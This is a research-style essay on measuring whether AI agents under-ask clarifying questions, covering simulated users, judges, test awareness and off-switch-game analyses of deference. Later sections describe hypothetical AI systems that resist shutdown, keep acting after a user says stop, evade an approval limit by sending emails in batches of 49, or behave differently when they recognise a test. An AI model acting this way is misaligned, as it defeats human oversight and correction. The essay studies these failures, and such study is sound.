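A lower curve could mean that the agent is unwilling to ask or that it is overconfident. To find out which, researchers could make another copy of the run and ask the agent how likely its reading of the user's intent is to be correct. Asking for this probability in the original run might itself prompt the agent to ask the user a question.

Researchers could plot how often each version of an agent asks questions against its stated confidence as well as its accuracy. If the new version asks less often than the old one at the same stated confidence, it now takes more uncertainty to make it ask. If it asks as often as before at each level of confidence, but its confidence has risen more than its accuracy, the problem is overconfidence.

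The block-building study has part of this evidence. In separate sessions, the models couldn't ask questions and instead rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On underspecified instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. GPT-5.1 was thus the most sensitive to Lisa's unreliability, but it never asked her a question in the sessions that allowed them.

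This fits unwillingness to ask better than overconfidence. But a rating on a four-point scale doesn't show whether GPT-5.1's confidence was below 75%, the point at which a question became worthwhile. Ratings in percentages would show that.

### An example with 100 paired tasks

In another invented example, two agents carry out 100 tasks with a cue and the same 100 tasks without it. The most common interpretation is right for 60 of the users, and a wrong guess does enough harm that an agent that is only 60% sure should ask.

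| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with the cue | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Correct assumptions, with the cue | 88 of 95 (92.6%) | 57 of 95 (60.0%) |
| 95% interval for that accuracy | 86–96% | 50–69% |
| Questions, without the cue | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for percentages near 0 or 100. Agent A's accuracy is clearly above the 60% baseline, and Agent B's can't be distinguished from it. The difference between the agents is about 33 points, with an interval from 21 to 44 if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

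The five tasks that each agent asked about can't change this conclusion. If the forced answers on those tasks ranged from all wrong to all right, Agent A's accuracy over all 100 tasks would range from 88% to 93%, and Agent B's from 57% to 62%. Without the cue, selection matters much more, because Agent A makes only 20 assumptions. If 12 of them were right, the confidence interval would run from 39% to 78%. Estimating its accuracy properly would require forced answers on the other 80 tasks.

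Agent A uses the cue when there is one and usually asks when there isn't, as the better-inference explanation predicts. Agent B's 57 correct assumptions are exactly what it would get by always choosing the common reading, if three of the five users it asked meant that reading. It asks equally rarely in both conditions, as one would expect if it never used the cue. At 60% accuracy, it should have asked about most of the tasks in both conditions. If both agents' assumptions are 60% accurate without the cue, Agent A would make about eight wrong assumptions in that condition and Agent B about 38.

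Confidence ratings would show whether Agent B is unwilling to ask or overconfident. The table doesn't show that training caused its behaviour, because it has no earlier version of Agent B for comparison.

Another agent, Agent C, could get 88 of 95 right with the cue but ask only five times without it. It would infer intent as well as Agent A does, but it would guess when the cue is missing. The two agents would look identical when the cue is present.

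### How often people ask

A study could compare agents with people doing the same work, because people also leave many ambiguities unquestioned. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* examined 100 conversations in which one person, the architect, told another, the builder, how to build a structure in the game Minecraft. The conversations contained 40 ambiguous references, such as "the previous one". Only one of these ambiguities was close to the subject of a later clarifying question. The builders mostly acted on an assumption and let the architect correct them.

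The builders did ask about other things. The same conversations contained 182 clarifying questions, typically about task details such as colour or orientation, and 218 requests for confirmation, such as "like that?". Acting first sometimes wasted effort. One builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side", guessed what that meant and had to make extensive changes.

Sixteen of the ambiguous references were to objects in the game. Llama 3.3 70B asked about the ambiguity five times in these cases, and the human builders never did. But the models' instructions required them to ask if anything might be unclear, and only one person judged which questions were relevant. The study also didn't measure whether the models' questions would have helped.

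An agent that rarely asks about ambiguous wording isn't necessarily less willing to ask than a person. But the Minecraft builders had an architect watching and could easily move a block, whereas someone about to email thousands of customers might well ask first. A fair human baseline would give people the same files, tools and stakes as the agent. It would record the questions they ask and also the answers they give when they have to choose without asking.

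The study with Pia and Lisa comes closer to this. Half of the human participants, 40 people, asked at least one question. They asked on 27.5% of Pia's instructions and 37.1% of Lisa's. They asked Lisa, the unreliable partner, more often even though they received no answers and so couldn't improve their results by asking. An agent should likewise ask an unreliable user more often than a reliable one, even if its overall ask rate differs from a person's.

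### Simulated users who reveal too much

Most of these tests would need a simulated user, and simulated users tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that an agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with human users and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated users volunteered relevant information at the start and stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes. In a study of assumptions, a user like this would supply missing information before the agent had to ask or assume, so an agent that never asked would seem to infer intent well.

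Simulated users can bias results in either direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in four countries. The simulations made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Switching the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

Strict rules for simulated users help control what an agent can learn by asking. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals a hidden detail only when a question matches it, and its other replies contain no hints. But a question that matches several details reveals all of them, so an agent can score well with one broad question. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal assistants, deletes a fact from the simulated user's information and checks whether the user then admits not knowing it.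 It also measures how often the user reveals more than the question called for. Reviewing the replies by hand is practical too. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) did this for 312 replies and found only four that were wrong.

A simulated user who answers badly causes the opposite problem, especially in training, where the model can learn to ask less. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* trained a model with *CIGAsk*, a method that rewards useful questions. The model asked for clarification in 87% of ambiguous cases when GPT-4o played the user, but in 46% when a much smaller model did. The smaller model's answer fitted the hidden intent in only one of eight cases checked. This gives limited support to the argument from incentives, since the model asked less when asking was less useful, but the training used a bad simulated user rather than no user.

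Researchers should repeat the main comparison using human participants. When Pranav M R and colleagues did this with 76 people, the trained assistant produced images closer to the target than the untrained one did. Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per image from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one. In simulations, however, training had made the assistant ask more questions. This difference may be due to the set-up, because the assistant decided when to stop in the simulations, while the participants decided in the human study.

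### Judges and intents that fit any result

A language model that judges the results may accept any plausible reading of the request if it is given only the request and the finished work. It would accept the aquarium price, for example, because that price answers the question as written. The judge also needs the recorded intent and a specific question about each choice, such as whether the price covers children from other states. Researchers can test the judge beforehand by giving it polished results that follow the wrong reading.

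Researchers can also make this kind of mistake if they decide, after seeing the results, that a user "obviously" meant one thing or that a cue was clearer than it was. They should publish the intents, the baseline and the planned analysis before running the agents. They could also show the cues to people who don't know the intents and ask what each user meant. If only 70% of those people choose the recorded intent, an agent that gets 70% right may be making good use of a weak cue.

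### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might ask more questions than usual because it recognises a test of how it handles ambiguity. Clues include a special tool for asking questions and a request with a single conspicuous gap. It might instead ask fewer if it has learned that nobody answers questions in tests. Either effect could make the results a poor guide to ordinary use. Comparing two versions of the agent doesn't remove the problem, because the newer one may be better at recognising tests.

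Researchers could hide ambiguous requests among many complete ones, base the requests on real work, and let the agent ask questions in an ordinary message. They could also compare how often the agent asks in the test with how often it asks about similar requests in everyday use. If the agent's written reasoning mentions a test, they should analyse that run separately. But an agent can react to a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such comments is only weak evidence that it didn't react.

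### Errors with unequal costs

When a study measures only accuracy, a wrong font counts as much as an email to the wrong customers. Suppose one agent makes seven wrong assumptions, each with a severity score of 5, and another makes two, each with a score of 100. The second agent is more accurate, but its errors add up to 200, compared with 35 for the first. Researchers should assign a severity score to each possible error before the run and report the total alongside the accuracy.

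Pranav M R and colleagues had a model rate the importance of each hidden detail in a picture, but weighting the scores by these ratings made little difference. The weighted and unweighted scores had a correlation of at least 0.985 and ranked the assistants identically. Details of a picture probably differ much less in importance than the actions of an agent that can send money or delete files.

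## If the assumptions are right, is asking less harmless?

Suppose a careful study found that a new version of an agent asks half as many questions because it infers intent better. For most requests, that would be good, since users would get the same results with fewer interruptions. But besides supplying missing information, questions show users that there is a choice to make and give them a chance to say no.

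### What users gain from fewer questions

Even a sensible question takes up the user's time. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical household robot that asks whether it should shut off every time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a couch cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. Its owner might also start answering without listening, and then the questions would no longer prevent mistakes.

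Some questions fail because the user doesn't know the answer. Most users can share an error message, but few can say in what order a program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem in *Asking What Matters*, using reports of software problems. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reports to leave out some details, and a model then questioned a simulated user before a coding agent started work. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't.

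As the agent asked more questions, its success levelled off or declined, and a smaller share of its questions were answerable. This may be partly because harder problems lead to more questions.

They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that were answerable, relevant to the fix, specific to the problem and not already answered in the report. The table shows how the same coding agent did on 250 shortened reports when its questions came from different sources.

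| Source of questions | Questions per report | Answerable | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | – | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| CLARITI, trained without the reward for answerability | 2.5 | 34% | 24.4% |
| No questions, full report | – | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI did as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, with a difference of only three problems solved out of 250. It devoted 26.4% of its questions to error information, the type most closely associated with success, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.

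Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the version trained without the answerability reward that unanswerable questions harm performance. The table only weakly supports this. GPT-5 Nano's questions were no more answerable, yet they raised success to 29.6%, and no model did worse than asking nothing. Agents that asked nothing solved only about half as many problems as those given the full report, so these results favour asking a few good questions over asking none.

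### Rare errors and unnoticed choices

High average accuracy can hide rare but serious errors. A user might gladly answer dozens of questions to prevent one email that reveals confidential prices to every customer.

Asking when the stakes are high works if the agent can tell which requests are risky, but that may depend on the same information it lacks. For example, "clean up the old files" is much riskier if there is no backup. An agent that wrongly assumes there is one will underestimate the harm of deleting the wrong files.

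A user who is never asked may also not notice that the agent made a choice. Suppose the agent correctly counts customers with a paid order as active, and the manager gets the right list in March. If the company changes its definition in June, the manager won't think to tell the agent, because she never knew it was relying on one. A question can also help people decide what they want. If the agent had asked about customers who logged in without buying anything, the manager might have realised they were the people she most needed to email.

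An agent can deal with much of this by stating its assumptions, which takes little effort but doesn't make them correct. The manager will probably skip a list of forty, so the agent has to pick out the few that matter. That takes much the same judgement as choosing what to ask.

Another reply is that agents can keep their actions reversible, for example by saving the emails as drafts or moving old files to a folder instead of deleting them. But this only helps if someone notices the mistake, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

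### What a chance to say no is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calculates what an agent gains by letting a person overrule it, to find out when an AI system would allow people to switch it off. The model applies more widely, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the model as a case of an agent that can defer a decision to a human supervisor.

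In the game, an agent is considering an action that has value *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the agent has only probabilities. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person who judges correctly will allow the action when *U* is positive and switch the agent off when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], an average over the agent's probabilities. Without waiting, the best the agent can do is max(E[*U*], 0). The gain from deferring to the person is the difference:

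E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose sending a batch of emails is worth +10 if the agent has the right list and −40 if it has the wrong one, and the agent is 95% sure its list is right. Sending at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5. Waiting for the user to check the proposal is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because the user stops the emails if the list is wrong, so the gain from waiting is 2.0. If the agent is 99% sure, sending at once is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 9.9, so the gain is only 0.4. If the user's effort in checking reduces the value of waiting by 1, the agent should wait when it is 95% sure and send at once when it is 99% sure.

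Here the user can only allow the action or stop it, so the proposal is more like a request for permission than a clarifying question. If the user could also tell the agent which list was right, the gain at 95% would be 2.5 instead of 2.0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, the gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. But people make mistakes. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. The table adds a user who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether or not the emails are right.

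| Agent's confidence | Value of acting at once | Gain from waiting, user always right | Gain from waiting, user wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 0.4 | −0.63 |

So the more confident agent would do better not to consult this user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for an agent whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

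gain = *σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × P(correction).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, and its slope *π*′ measures how strongly the decision depends on that value. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's judgement, and the second is the loss the corrections would cause if they were random. As the agent becomes more certain, *σ*² shrinks and so does the benefit. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if the person is not fully rational, the agent will keep deferring only if it is uncertain.

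Deferring less is sound if the agent's certainty is warranted. But suppose the agent is 99% sure and right only 95% of the time. It then values waiting at 0.4 when waiting is worth 2.0. If the inconvenience of a check to the user is 1, the agent will skip the check and leave the user worse off on average.

A designer can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Too much doubt makes it less effective, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

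A check can still be useful when the agent knows exactly what the user wants, because the user may know other relevant facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent could know a person's preferences exactly and still choose an action that the person knows would be disastrous. For example, the manager might have just heard that the product in the email has been recalled. The agent can also know things that the person doesn't, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that it will then sometimes avoid being switched off, even when it is assisting a perfectly rational person.

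### Fully updated deference

If an agent defers because it is uncertain, it may stop deferring once it has learned everything it can. This objection, called *fully updated deference*, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the objection and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*.

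The post describes a very powerful AI system that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off. The system should allow this, according to the reasoning of the off-switch game, since people will then pursue what they really want. But it can instead resist, find out which of its three theories is right, and act on that one. It estimates that this is better, because it expects to achieve the goal more fully than people would.

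In the post's version of the story, the system asks people their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips. The question is good and the answer is true, but neither can help because the system doesn't consider the possibility of what people actually want.

Russell replies that the system should start with weak assumptions and learn gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission while it is unsure. It could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had ruled out everything else from the start. He also argues that continuing to observe people is itself an action, and that the system should check with them unless it is sure they would allow it. He thinks that if the system's final model were only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

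Yudkowsky answers that the system will stop deferring, even if uncertain, once it expects no further evidence that would resolve its doubts. Since it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself now. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from what they value.

According to the post, Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI system could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument holds if this could happen, and Russell's holds if it couldn't. The post also notes that current training methods offer no natural way to build in this kind of uncertainty, though Russell thinks future systems may combine them with more programmable methods. The argument is therefore about what ideal agents would have reason to do and doesn't predict how today's office agents behave.

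A milder version of the problem could occur in everyday work. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an adviser on the post imagines an assistant that is convinced its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When the owner asks for chocolate, the assistant decides she is reluctant to admit to such plain tastes. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the assistant could explain away any answer.

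*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which such an error leaves a person worse off than having no agent. The agent has a 10% chance of a sign error that makes it count a certain loss as a gain, and the loss arises half the time. So in 5% of cases, the agent does something worth −50, whatever the person tells it. That lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the best possible outcome is worth (2).

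*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found in simulations that a robot obeyed fewer orders as it learned what a person wanted. If its model of the person was right, this was an improvement, because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own interests. But a robot whose model left out something the person cared about obeyed less often than it should have. An office agent that considers speed and cost but not confidentiality could be overconfident for the same reason. Milli and colleagues recommend designing robots to err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

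In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that an AI agent might not value learning about people's preferences, and that even if it did, it might not learn the right ones.

### Information and permission

In the off-switch game, the person's decision matters because it gives the agent information about *U*. An agent that treats "stop" only as information may have reason to carry on. Suppose the agent that is 99% sure of its list proposes the emails to the user who is wrong 10% of the time, and the user says stop. This user would say stop 10% of the time when the list is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the agent should still be about 92% sure that the list is right. Sending the emails then has an expected value of 5.8, so the agent sends them. An agent that started out 95% sure would drop to 68% and stop, because sending would then have an expected value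 of −6.1.

Most users would expect both agents to stop. A bank clerk might know exactly which bill a customer wants to pay, but still needs the customer's instruction to pay it. The clerk learns nothing new from the customer's "yes" but gets permission to act. If the customer says no, the clerk can't pay the bill, even if not paying seems unwise. Similarly, an agent that infers intent perfectly doesn't need to ask clarifying questions, but it may still need permission to spend money or write to people in the user's name.

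An agent can also infer when someone wants to be consulted. If the manager wants to approve every mass email, an agent with an accurate model of her will ask. But permission is most valuable as a safeguard when that model is wrong, and then the agent may also be wrong about when she wants to be consulted.

A better reply is that users can give permission in advance. The manager could let the agent send routine reminders but require approval for anything that goes to more than 50 people. This avoids most of the interruptions, and the agent's authority to send a mass email no longer depends on how sure it is of what she wants.

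Carey shows that such a rule can help but that an agent may be able to evade it. In the game with the sign error, the person can order a safe action worth 1 and tell the agent to shut down if it does something else. If the agent has to follow the shutdown order, the person gets 0.9 on average instead of a loss. But if the faulty agent can avoid the situation in which the person can shut it down, it will, and the average result is negative again. An office agent could similarly get around the manager's rule by sending the emails in batches of 49.

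In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes making deference a goal in its own right. The agent has separate goals for deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth and limiting its impact, all of which take priority over the task. Such an agent could drop every clarifying question it no longer needed and still obey an order to stop, even if it was sure the user was mistaken.
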